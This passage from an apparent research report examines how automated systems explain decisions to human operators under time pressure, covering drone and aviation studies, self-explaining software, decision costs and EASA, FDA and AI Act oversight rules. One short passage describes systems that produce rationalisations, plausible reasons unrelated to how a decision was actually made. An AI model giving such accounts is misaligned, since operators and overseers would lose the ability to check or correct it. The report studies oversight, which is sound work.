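In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover without accounting for the many other aircraft that would divert there too. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic, as did four of eight with hints, three of eight with both, and one of eight with only the table. Only the difference between recommendations alone and the plain table was statistically significant, and the groups were very small.

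The hints could also mislead. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe.

Preparation seemed to save time when it suited the emergency. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many had already settled on Casablanca for an urgent landing, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Preparation helped little when Hamburg closed, because the pilots had planned for a quick landing and now needed an airport convenient for Hamburg.

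Some pilots also questioned the system by editing its criteria to see whether their preferred airport would move up the list. Those who succeeded took the result as confirmation, which is risky because a recommendation that appears only after the pilot has relaxed the criteria is not an independent second opinion. Operators who adjust the weights in an argument network could mislead themselves in the same way. One pilot had a more useful outcome, reconsidering a favourite airport after failing to get the system to recommend it.

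Most of the pilots' questions were simpler than "why this and not that?". Three asked why the system had made a particular recommendation, but 17 asked exactly what it had taken into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A clear label can show that before the flight. The drone operator can likewise compare the ridge with the river before launch and note that the choice changes at 23 knots. If a report of 25 knots then arrives before the drone reaches the ridge, the operator already knows which route to order.

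## Producing an explanation inside the control loop, and choosing the moment

A planner that compares two drone routes has to produce the comparison while the drone is waiting or already in the air. Engineers face the same problem in other cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as cars or factory robots. Many of these systems are self-adaptive, meaning they change their own behaviour when conditions change. Nobody can write an explanation in advance for every situation such a system may meet, so the software has to assemble one while it runs. Designers also have to decide when an operator has time to read it.

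### Monitor, analyse, build, explain

Self-adaptive software often follows a four-step loop that IBM proposed. The software monitors the system, analyses whether anything needs to change, plans the change and executes it. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted this loop to produce explanations and called their version MAB-EX, for monitor, analyse, build and explain. Engineers can add it to an existing system, even one that does not adapt.

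The example is a road narrowed by roadworks. Each approaching car registers with a controller at the roadworks, and the controller tells the driver to pass or stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks clear.

To explain this, the software first monitors the car's lane and the controller's reply. It then analyses whether the situation calls for an explanation. In this example, the designers have specified that a refusal in that lane requires one. In other systems, a user's question or an irregular sensor reading could also start the process.

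To build the explanation, the software uses an explanation model, which links events to the reactions they cause. It finds two causes for the refusal: a car is already coming through from the other side, and an emergency vehicle has registered behind it. Finally, the software puts these causes into a form that suits the recipient, here a sentence on the driver's display.

The explanation model can be a tree. Its root is the event "vehicle stops", and each branch holds a possible reason, a condition the software can check and a prewritten sentence. Trees are easy to add to a finished system, but experts have to build them by hand and foresee every event. Alternatively, the model can consist of rules that a computer can run, each with its reason attached. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle has registered, the software can search back through earlier states to when the emergency vehicle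 arrived. It could also run the rules forward to estimate when the driver may pass.

The driver can check the sentence, because the oncoming car should soon come into view. But the software takes the causes it displays from the controller's records. If a car has left the narrow section and the controller has not deleted it from those records, the display will show traffic that is not there.

*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) proposes saving labour by extracting explanation models from the formal models that engineers already use to specify and verify a system. Its example is a timed automaton, a diagram of states in which certain conditions, including time limits, must be met to move from one state to another. For example, a car may enter a crossing only if it has the highest priority and no other car's path conflicts with its own. The software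 can use those conditions as the reasons for entering.

Designers then hide details that the recipient doesn't need, partly because a large model may take too long to process when time is short. They also add reasons that are missing from the formal model. For example, the automaton may specify only that a car brakes because one number must not exceed another, so an expert has to add that the second number comes from a traffic rule. Schwammberger and Klös had not yet implemented the process.

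A specification describes what a system should do, so an explanation drawn from it may give a legitimate reason for an action the system took in error. If a programming error makes the car enter the crossing too early, the specification still contains only the legitimate reasons for entering. Before the software displays a reason, it therefore has to check that the reason actually applied.

What counts as an explanation also depends on who receives it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), gives the example of a navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. A log of incoming traffic messages would explain the detour to an engineer, but the driver needs that information presented as a symbol on the map or a short message about an accident.

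### When the model has no answer

Blumreiter and colleagues consider an autonomous car that makes an emergency manoeuvre because the weather suddenly turns extreme. If the explanation model does not cover this behaviour, the software cannot build an explanation at the time. A learning algorithm or a human expert can add the behaviour to the model so that the software can explain it later or the next time it happens, but that is too late for an operator who had to respond the first time. Operators also need help most during unforeseen events, as Vicente and Rasmussen argued about process plants.

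The display can still show that the system's behaviour matches no known cause. Like a warning about operating limits, this message could justify an override if it appeared much more often with wrong decisions than with right ones. The operator would then have to work out what to do instead.

Software that always supplies a reason would remove this warning. Blumreiter and colleagues mention systems that produce rationalisations, which are plausible reasons that need not reflect how the system actually made its decision. Such a system could offer a familiar reason for a manoeuvre that nobody had foreseen.

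### Explanation as an action with a cost

Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, treat explaining as one of the actions a self-adaptive system can take, and describe each explanation by its content, effect and cost. An explanation can help the operator understand a decision and judge how far to rely on it. But even a correct explanation takes time to read, which can delay action, and the operator may still judge badly.

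To decide when an explanation is worthwhile, Li and colleagues use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which is a program that analyses a mathematical description of a system whose behaviour is partly random. The engineer lists the system's possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of every result and a score for how good each result is. One state might be "decision pending, 60 seconds left, operator busy". PRISM can then calculate which action in each state leads to the highest expected score, taking later steps into account. The resulting policy might be to explain a decision when 60 seconds remain but not when 15 do.

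A companion report to *Explanations for human-on-the-loop* applies the method to a secure industrial control system. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) illustrates the same approach with a news website under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests. Explanation is one of several tactics the website's defences can use. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) covers operators who also make physical changes that software cannot.

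### Reading against the clock

To override a wrong automated decision, an operator must make the right call and have enough time to act on it. The chance of success is the probability of making the right call multiplied by the probability of then having enough time. Reading an explanation may raise the first probability but lower the second.

| | Right call | Acts in time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
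| Longer window, no explanation | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Longer window, explanation | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Shorter window, no explanation | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Shorter window, explanation | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The same explanation helps in the longer window and hurts in the shorter one. It raises the chance of success only if the operator keeps more than 0.60/0.85, or about 71 per cent, of the original chance of acting in time. The operator keeps 84 per cent of that chance in the longer window and 38 per cent in the shorter one.

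A brief explanation may work better than a full one when time is short. If it raised the operator's chance of deciding correctly only to 0.70 but left a 0.75 chance of acting in time, the chance of success in the shorter window would be 0.53, higher than with the full explanation or none. Designers can therefore include several versions of an explanation in the calculation and use the model checker to select one for the time available.

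So far the example covers only wrong decisions. When a right decision goes ahead by default, an operator who runs out of time does no harm. To include these cases, suppose again that a missed error causes a loss of 5 and a needless override a loss of 1. Suppose also that the operator judges right and wrong decisions equally well, and that the system could instead stop every decision automatically. The table shows the expected loss per 100 decisions when 5 or 30 per cent of them are wrong.

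| | Longer window, 5% wrong | Shorter window, 5% wrong | Longer window, 30% wrong | Shorter window, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let every decision stand | 25 | 25 | 150 | 150 |
| Ask the operator, no explanation | 47 | 43 | 91 | 100 |
| Ask the operator, with explanation | 19 | 23 | 56 | 115 |
| Stop every decision automatically | 95 | 95 | 70 | 70 |

When 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, asking the operator without giving an explanation is worse than not asking, because the operator rejects so many right decisions. Giving an explanation is the best choice even in the shorter window. There it lowers the share of errors caught from 48 to 26 per cent, but it cuts the share of right decisions overridden from 32 to 4.5 per cent, and most decisions are right. However, it is only about two units better than letting every decision stand, and that gain could disappear if reading the explanation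 distracted the operator from other work.

When 30 per cent of the automated decisions are wrong, giving the operator an explanation is the best option in the longer window. In the shorter window, it is worse than asking the operator without an explanation, and automatically stopping every decision is best.

These results depend on probabilities that designers have to measure with the system's own operators. If operators in the shorter window could read the explanation and still act in time 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, their chance of catching an error would be 0.51, which is higher than with no explanation.

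### What to do when the window is too short

Operators can learn some of the explanation before they need it, as in the briefing on the ship's collision-avoidance aid. Training can teach a drone operator that rain on the lens often causes false detections, so the word "rain" is enough warning during a mission.

A system can also alert the operator shortly before a decision is due. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of preparation. According to the project report *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (CPS-VO, 2021), an advance notice can help operators focus on the coming task and understand its context. Whether to send one depends partly on the operator's training and on how likely they are to ignore it.

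Suppose the notice lets an operator read the explanation before the shorter window opens. The chance of a right call is then 0.85 and the chance of acting in time stays at 0.80, so the chance of success is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. If operators ignore half of the notices and decide those cases without an explanation, the average falls to 0.58, which is still above the 0.48 they would achieve with no explanations at all. The system must be able to predict early enough that a decision is coming, which rules out sudden emergencies.

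When waiting is safe, the system can hold the action until the operator has had time to check it. A drone can hover for half a minute before it follows someone it has detected, but an aircraft on a collision course cannot stop. A hold turns the shorter window in the example into the longer one, but it uses battery charge and causes delay. If these add 0.1 units per hold, holding all 100 decisions adds 10 units. If 30 per cent of decisions are wrong, the total in the example still falls from 70 to 66, so holding is worthwhile. If only 5 per cent are wrong, the total rises from 23 to 29. A system should therefore hold only its more doubtful decisions.

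If nobody can check the action in time and waiting is dangerous, designers need a safe default. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), drones return to their launch point when the battery runs low or the signal fails. Defaults can also fail, as in one of the study's simulated missions, where the return command did not work and the drone needed a human pilot to prevent a crash.

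### Four drones and ninety seconds

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied how much a display should explain when several drones act at once. Their operator supervises the search for a missing person using a map, with live video from each drone at the side. The drones can change their own behaviour. For example, a drone flies lower and slower when it detects mist, and starts to follow a person when it detects one.

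In an early version of the display, a box beside the map gave details of each such change. When 26 students tried it on recorded missions, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then moved a short statement of the event and the drone's response next to the drone's symbol on the map. The larger box, which now included the relevant video frames, appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a set level.

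The researchers tested the new design with 78 people recruited online and seven people who had experience with drones. Each mission was a recording of about 90 seconds, which they paused to ask participants what was happening. The online participants watched one mission each, and the experts watched all five. In some missions, a drone reported mist or a person that was not there.

When a single event occurred, all the online participants understood what the drone was doing if it correctly reported mist, and 87.5 per cent did if it mistook an object for a person. When two events occurred at once, 64 per cent understood both if the display gave only the short statements, and 48 per cent did if it also gave the details. Only about 16 people watched each mission, so that gap amounts to two or three people, but it fits the participants' most frequent complaint, that things happened too fast.

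People could understand what a drone was doing without noticing that it was wrong. Five of the seven experts accepted a drone's false report of a person. Online participants correctly answered 23 per cent of the questions about the situation in that mission, compared with 62.5 per cent in the mission where a drone correctly reported mist.

The video could have exposed these errors, but few people had time to watch enough of it. More than 80 per cent of the online participants looked at the drone's video, or mentioned wanting to, when there was one event, but only about 20 per cent looked at both videos when there were two. In the mission with two short statements, all seven experts confirmed that one drone had found a real person, but only two noticed that the other had wrongly reported mist.

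That second drone's confidence was high, so the display left out its detailed explanation. Showing details only when confidence is low gives operators less to read, but it hides the evidence when a system is wrong with high confidence. Designers could instead keep one small piece of evidence on the screen for every event, such as the video frame in which the drone detected mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. The experiment cannot establish this, because every mission included explanations, leaving no measure of how many people would have accepted the false reports without them. It does show that people given explanations of this kind missed many errors. Because the missions were recordings, the experiment also could not measure whether anyone would have overridden a drone in time.

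The study recommends showing no more than four important pieces of information, because participants reported about four correctly on average. When a drone has low confidence, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend prompting the operator to inspect the video, which they expect to work better than a confidence score alone. The display was more successful when it requested the operator's help. In the mission where the return command failed, it showed a blinking symbol and a request for manual control, and six of the seven experts noticed the failure and would have taken over.

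Drivers have even less time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues on semi-autonomous cars, in which drivers needed to know why the car was acting to keep driving well. Schwammberger and Klös report that drivers preferred a reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", to a description of the action, such as "The car is braking", and drove most safely when given both. A driver can already feel the car braking, but "Obstacle ahead" tells them where to look and what to look for, so they have a reason to override the car if the road is empty.

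### Controllers that learned by trial and error

The explanation models in MAB-EX depend on someone knowing why the system acts as it does. That knowledge may not exist for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward over time. The finished controller is often a neural network with no written rules to consult.

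Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, present a software library that produces counterfactual explanations for such controllers. They tested it on a simulated bicycle-sharing scheme with five stations. The controller receives 38 figures, including the number of bicycles at each station and the weather. It decides how many bicycles to move, up to ten, and where to collect and deliver them.

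Three of the library's four methods simulate sequences of actions, starting from the present or an earlier point, and search them for a situation in which the controller would have chosen differently. The fourth uses a neural network trained to alter a situation so that the controller's choice changes.

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Realistic situations | Figures changed |
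|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | None | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| Evolutionary search, from the present | None | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| Evolutionary search, from the past | None | 71 s | 100% | 59% |
| Neural network | About 16 hours | Under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |

An operator with one minute could use only the 35-second search or the neural network. The search would leave 25 seconds to read the explanation and act. The network generates situations at once, but nearly a fifth of them are impossible, such as a station holding more bicycles than it has room for. Software could filter these out, but the operator would then have no explanation in those cases.

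Reading the result would take time too. The network changes about 26 of the 38 figures on average, and even the tree search changes about 12. An operator in a hurry has no use for an explanation like "The controller would have chosen differently if these 26 figures had been different."

For their test, Gajcin and colleagues selected 100 situations in which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value. Designers could use a similar rule to decide which situations to explain, and start searching for an explanation before anyone asks. Gajcin and colleagues measured only the software's output and left user tests to future work.

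Reward decomposition avoids the search. Designers split the reward into parts, and the controller learns a separate estimate of each part for every action. The bicycle controller's reward would be easy to split, because the controller loses 100 points each time a customer wants a bicycle and cannot get one, and 0.01 points for each bicycle moved. Suppose the controller is choosing between moving ten bicycles and leaving them where they are.

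| | Expected shortage | Points lost to shortage | Points lost to moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ten bicycles | 2 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Leave them | 5 | 500 | 0 |

The table gives a reason for the move and shows that the controller counts one missing bicycle as much as moving 10,000. An operator who knows that only one van is running today can see that the controller gives transport almost no weight, and may prefer to save the van for a busier station. The figures are available as soon as the controller decides, but designers have to set up the separate estimates before training. As with other explanations built from a system's own data, a faulty sensor would make the figures wrong.

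### Few working systems, fewer tests

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 papers on systems that explain themselves. Only 24 met its definition of self-explainability, which requires a system to generate explanations of its own behaviour while running. The review excluded methods that only rank inputs, such as SHAP, because a ranking does not give a reason for the behaviour. Most of the 24 papers present concepts or, at most, early demonstrations, and researchers have no agreed standard for evaluating them.

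The definition from Beyer and colleagues is also broader than an operator needs. It includes explanations that arrive during the action, shortly afterwards or in a later investigation, but only those that arrive within the time window can help an operator challenge a decision.

The existing demonstrations are modest. Ziesche and colleagues use a neural network to detect unusual behaviour in a model car and match it to a list of known causes. Kridalukmana and colleagues add explanations to videos from a driving simulator. Beyer and colleagues describe MAB-EX itself as largely conceptual, with only a partial prototype.

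Operators have used some of the underlying techniques. Blumreiter and colleagues cite work by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues on autonomous underwater vehicles, in which operators could question a conversational program that drew its answers from a tree of causes. The answers improved the operators' understanding of what the vehicles were doing, why, and how they worked. But operators who understand a vehicle well can still miss a wrong decision, as the experts did when they accepted the drone's false report of a person.

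## Rules for operator explanations, and how to test one

Regulators have begun to specify what an explanation should let its recipient do. The European Union's aviation regulator, the US medical regulator and the EU's AI Act set different rules, and each affects what a developer has to put on the screen.

### The aviation objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Before formal rules exist, this concept paper tells manufacturers what the agency is likely to expect. Ten of its objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover what pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need to know about a system's results while they work with it.

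Under EXP-10, the developer decides how much explanation each output needs. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous. EXP-12 sets the main standard, which is that the recipient must be able to use the explanation to "assess the appropriateness of the decision". This is close to Fok and Weld's idea of a checkable answer.

EASA suggests six kinds of content for such an explanation. The table applies them to the advisory to turn aircraft A 10 degrees right to avoid aircraft B.

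| Suggested content | What a controller might see |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep A and B at least 5 miles apart |
| Assumptions and context of the training | Trained on traffic at cruising altitude |
| Usual way of reasoning | Looks for the smallest turn that passes behind |
| Context taken into account | Present course and speed of both aircraft |
| Trade-offs | Short detour preferred to wide separation |
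| Sources of data | Radar |

A controller could read all six lines without learning that the turn leaves only 4.9 miles between the aircraft. The list only gives examples, so a developer can add the predicted separation, and EXP-12 is a good reason to do so. But a developer who used the list as a checklist could complete it and still hide the error.

### How much detail, and when

Under EXP-13, developers should match an explanation's level of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. EASA expects concise explanations when time is short and more detailed ones when the workload is low. EXP-14 covers systems that can vary the level of detail. The designer can set a default, users can choose a level in advance, or the system can adapt the level within limits its designers set.

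Basing an explanation's level of detail on the user's trust in the system is risky. EASA reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while a doubtful user may want more. But if the trust is misplaced, the shorter explanation may omit the fact that would have exposed an error. A safer design would let users shorten the reasons but would always show the evidence needed to check the decision.

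EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover timing and further details on request. Some explanation can come before the operation, because users who have learned in training how a system works can interpret its behaviour for themselves. EASA recommends that users be informed during the operation before the system takes any action that affects how they conduct the operation. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the undercarriage, because the aircraft will fly differently. Information about short-term, tactical actions should generally come before the action, while information about longer-term strategy can come as the system carries it out.

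The agency also accepts explanations given after the action, and writes that in a time-critical situation the user would not need or benefit from an explanation in real time. This is hard to reconcile with its request for concise explanations in such situations. The agency may be right about a long account of the system's reasoning, but an operator who is supposed to stop a wrong action needs some evidence while there is still time to stop it.

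EXP-17 requires the developer to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA does not suggest how to demonstrate this. Under EXP-18, training must include procedures for responding when the system reports that it is outside its operating limits or that its confidence is low. Under EXP-19, users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 draft

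On 10 November 2025, EASA took a step from guidance towards rules by publishing a proposal, NPA 2025-07. The agency describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with people as a team (Level 2). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

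In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, the agency explains that the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn while in use. The ban on learning helps operators because what they know about a system's weaknesses stays true until the next documented update. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any framework that could appear to grant AI operational authority in safety-critical settings. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers.

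A further draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The 2024 paper had already divided this level into 3A, where a person can override the system when necessary but does not watch it all the time, and 3B, where there is no user.

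Level 3A gives the operator the switch described at the start, with even less time to understand the situation. One of EASA's examples is a person on the ground managing several drones. In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerts, overrides and recovery as parts of a workable human role.

### The medical rule on independent review

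The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers explanations when it decides which software to regulate. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that does not bind developers, explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment.

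To meet this criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the required inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's data match the criteria in practice guidelines, and flags any missing inputs. A doctor who knows the missing test result can reconsider the list.

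Lack of time is the main obstacle to independent review. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time for that review. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Such software may still reach the market, but FDA regulates it as a device.

Quite similar products can differ on whether they meet the fourth criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, contrasts software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease with software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which fails the criterion. Software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury also fails, while a similar product for chronic back pain can pass. An alarm for sepsis or stroke fails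 too.

Two law firms have criticised this approach. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that physicians routinely make urgent decisions and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004.

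The citation offers little support for the concern, but the concern is reasonable. In the MUFASA experiment, air traffic controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic than in light traffic. Covington's complaint is harder to answer, but it could help to measure how long clinicians need to check a recommendation and how long they have. If most need four minutes and have only two, they cannot review it independently, but if they have an hour, urgency alone is a weak reason to assume that they can't.

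### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

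The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The text adopted that year set 2 August 2026 as the start date for obligations on most high-risk systems, including human oversight, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The Act excludes military systems such as Patriot. It affects aviation through changes to aviation law, which is why the agency's 2025 proposal follows the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

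| | EASA's 2024 objectives | FDA's 2026 guidance | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must be able to do | Assess whether a decision is appropriate | Review the basis of a recommendation | Interpret, disregard, override and stop |
| When time is short | A concise explanation, or one afterwards | Software remains a regulated device | No specific rule |
| Legal force | Guidance ahead of formal rules | Non-binding interpretation of a law | Binding law, applied in phases |

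EASA's standard is the most useful for designing a display because it concerns the particular decision. A clinician might review the basis of a recommendation, find it sensible and still miss that one blood test belongs to another patient. Article 14 adds the power to act, which operators need for a correct judgment to have any effect.

None of these texts sets a minimum share of wrong decisions that the person must catch. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet its fourth criterion. This gap matters because a successful human check can reduce what a developer has to prove. Software that meets the FDA's criteria is not regulated as a device. In aviation, EASA suggests that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Neither concession is justified if the person seldom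 notices errors.

### Twelve assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why human checks on automated decisions fail. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed.

Two are about the technology: that a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over control when a case is unusual. Three are about the operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that suit the role. The other seven concern how people and systems work together:

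- Automation does not influence human judgment.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better in combination.
- Operators have suitable means of overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.

Several of these can fail at once, as they did in Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A better explanation would not have given advisers permission to override the algorithm where their managers opposed it.

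The EDPS argues that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a system is unfit for an exceptional case. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations.

The EDPS nevertheless recommends explainable systems and, where the stakes are high, prefers models simple enough for people to follow. The two positions are compatible because an explanation can help with ordinary decisions and mislead in unusual ones. A developer therefore has to test it on both kinds of decision.

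### What overseers asked for

Overseers want more than explanations. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Each group first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Many participants tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking there for points it had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

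The groups then discussed what they needed and built paper models of a better interface. Faas and colleagues identified four requests: a clear understanding of the role and its responsibilities, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and the AI.

Two of these would help an operator challenge a decision directly. Someone who knows that the AI often misjudges unusual answers can spend the 20 minutes on those, and someone with a clear role knows when they are expected to override the AI. The other two may keep people engaged over months of monitoring, but checking the tests they enjoy helps only if those tests contain the AI's errors. Grading also involves no emergencies, and the workshops collected needs and ideas rather than measuring which interface exposed more errors.

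### Planting wrong decisions

Developers can measure how well an explanation works by planting wrong decisions among right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones operators stop. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping operators alert, and notes that screeners learn immediately what they found or missed. In a test that compares displays, developers should withhold this feedback until the end, since it would teach operators what to look for.

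The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. Developers can take them from incidents, near misses and failures during development. For the conflict between A and B, the errors could include a turn slightly too small, an aircraft reported 5 miles behind its true position, and an aircraft about to turn onto the next part of its route. The solution space diagram shows only the first clearly, so a test using only turns of the wrong size would make the diagram look better than it is.

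Before the test, experts with plenty of time should confirm that each planted decision is wrong and record whether the operator's screens, or another available source, contain enough evidence to detect the error. If operators miss an error that no available evidence could have revealed, the developer needs to add a sensor or a data source, because rewording the explanation will not help.

Errors in the test should also be rare. In many of the experiments described earlier, a quarter to a third of the advice was wrong, and people who see an error every few minutes have a reason to keep checking. The EDPS warns that operators become less vigilant when failures are rare, so a display that works in a short experiment with frequent errors may do worse on an ordinary shift.

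The test should use trained operators with their usual workload and the real time limit. What happens when time runs out should also match real use, so if decisions take effect automatically, failing to stop a wrong one in time counts as a missed error. Overrides should also have realistic consequences, because operators who have to justify every override to a manager may reject fewer decisions than they would in a simulator.

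### Three displays and three results

A useful test compares at least three displays: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with the explanation, and the information in the explanation without the recommendation. With the third display, operators choose an action themselves. If they do better with the explanation than with the recommendation alone, the added information probably helped. If they catch more errors without the recommendation, it was probably drawing them towards wrong answers.

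With the last display, operators have nothing to override, so researchers can compare each operator's choice with the decision the system would have made. Avoiding the system's wrong action counts as a caught error, and departing from a right one counts as a needless override. Researchers should separately record whether the operator's own action was safe, since an operator can avoid the system's mistake by making a different one.

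Researchers should report caught errors and needless overrides separately. Suppose a test covers 3,000 decisions with each display, 150 of them wrong, and produces the following results. A missed error again counts five times as much as a needless override, and every override of a wrong decision corrects it.

| | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught | 90 of 150 (60%) | 114 of 150 (76%) |
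| Right decisions overridden | 285 of 2,850 (10%) | 570 of 2,850 (20%) |
| Cost of missed errors | 300 | 180 |
| Cost of needless overrides | 285 | 570 |
| Total cost | 585 | 750 |

The explanation did more harm than good because it made operators more willing to reject all decisions, right or wrong. It did not help them tell the two apart, since their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 with both displays. A developer who reported only caught errors would still call the explanation a success.

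The third result is the time to override. An average over successful overrides can mislead because it leaves out operators who ran out of time. Suppose five operators each have 60 seconds to stop the same error. Three stop it after 20, 25 and 30 seconds, and two are still checking at 60. The average successful time is 25 seconds, although two operators failed. Researchers should instead report the share of errors that operators stopped within 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds.

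When decisions are not urgent, the EDPS suggests asking operators for their own decision before they see the system's, which helps detect automation bias. An operator who changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the system's advice has been misled by it. Researchers should ask for these first decisions in a separate part of the test, because deciding first also changes how people use the advice.

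### Why rare errors require thousands of decisions

If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, a test with 400 decisions contains only 20 chances to catch an error. If operators catch 12 of them, or 60 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, so operators using the display might catch most errors or fewer than half. The same test measures needless overrides much more precisely, because it contains 380 correct decisions. If operators reject 38 of those, the interval runs from 7 to 13 per cent.

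Comparing two displays takes more data. Let p and q be the shares of wrong decisions that operators catch with each. The number of wrong decisions needed per display is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 per cent. The figure 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If an explanation raises the share of caught errors from 60 to 75 per cent, then

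n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 150.

If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, the test needs 3,000 decisions per display to include 150 wrong ones, or 9,000 for three displays. Reviewing them at one a minute would take 150 hours of operators' time. With only 400 decisions per display, the test would detect this improvement less than one time in five.

| Share of errors caught rises from 60% to | Wrong decisions needed per display | All decisions, 25% wrong | All decisions, 5% wrong | All decisions, 1% wrong |
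|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 320 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 75% | 150 | 600 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 65% | 1,470 | 5,880 | 29,400 | 147,000 |

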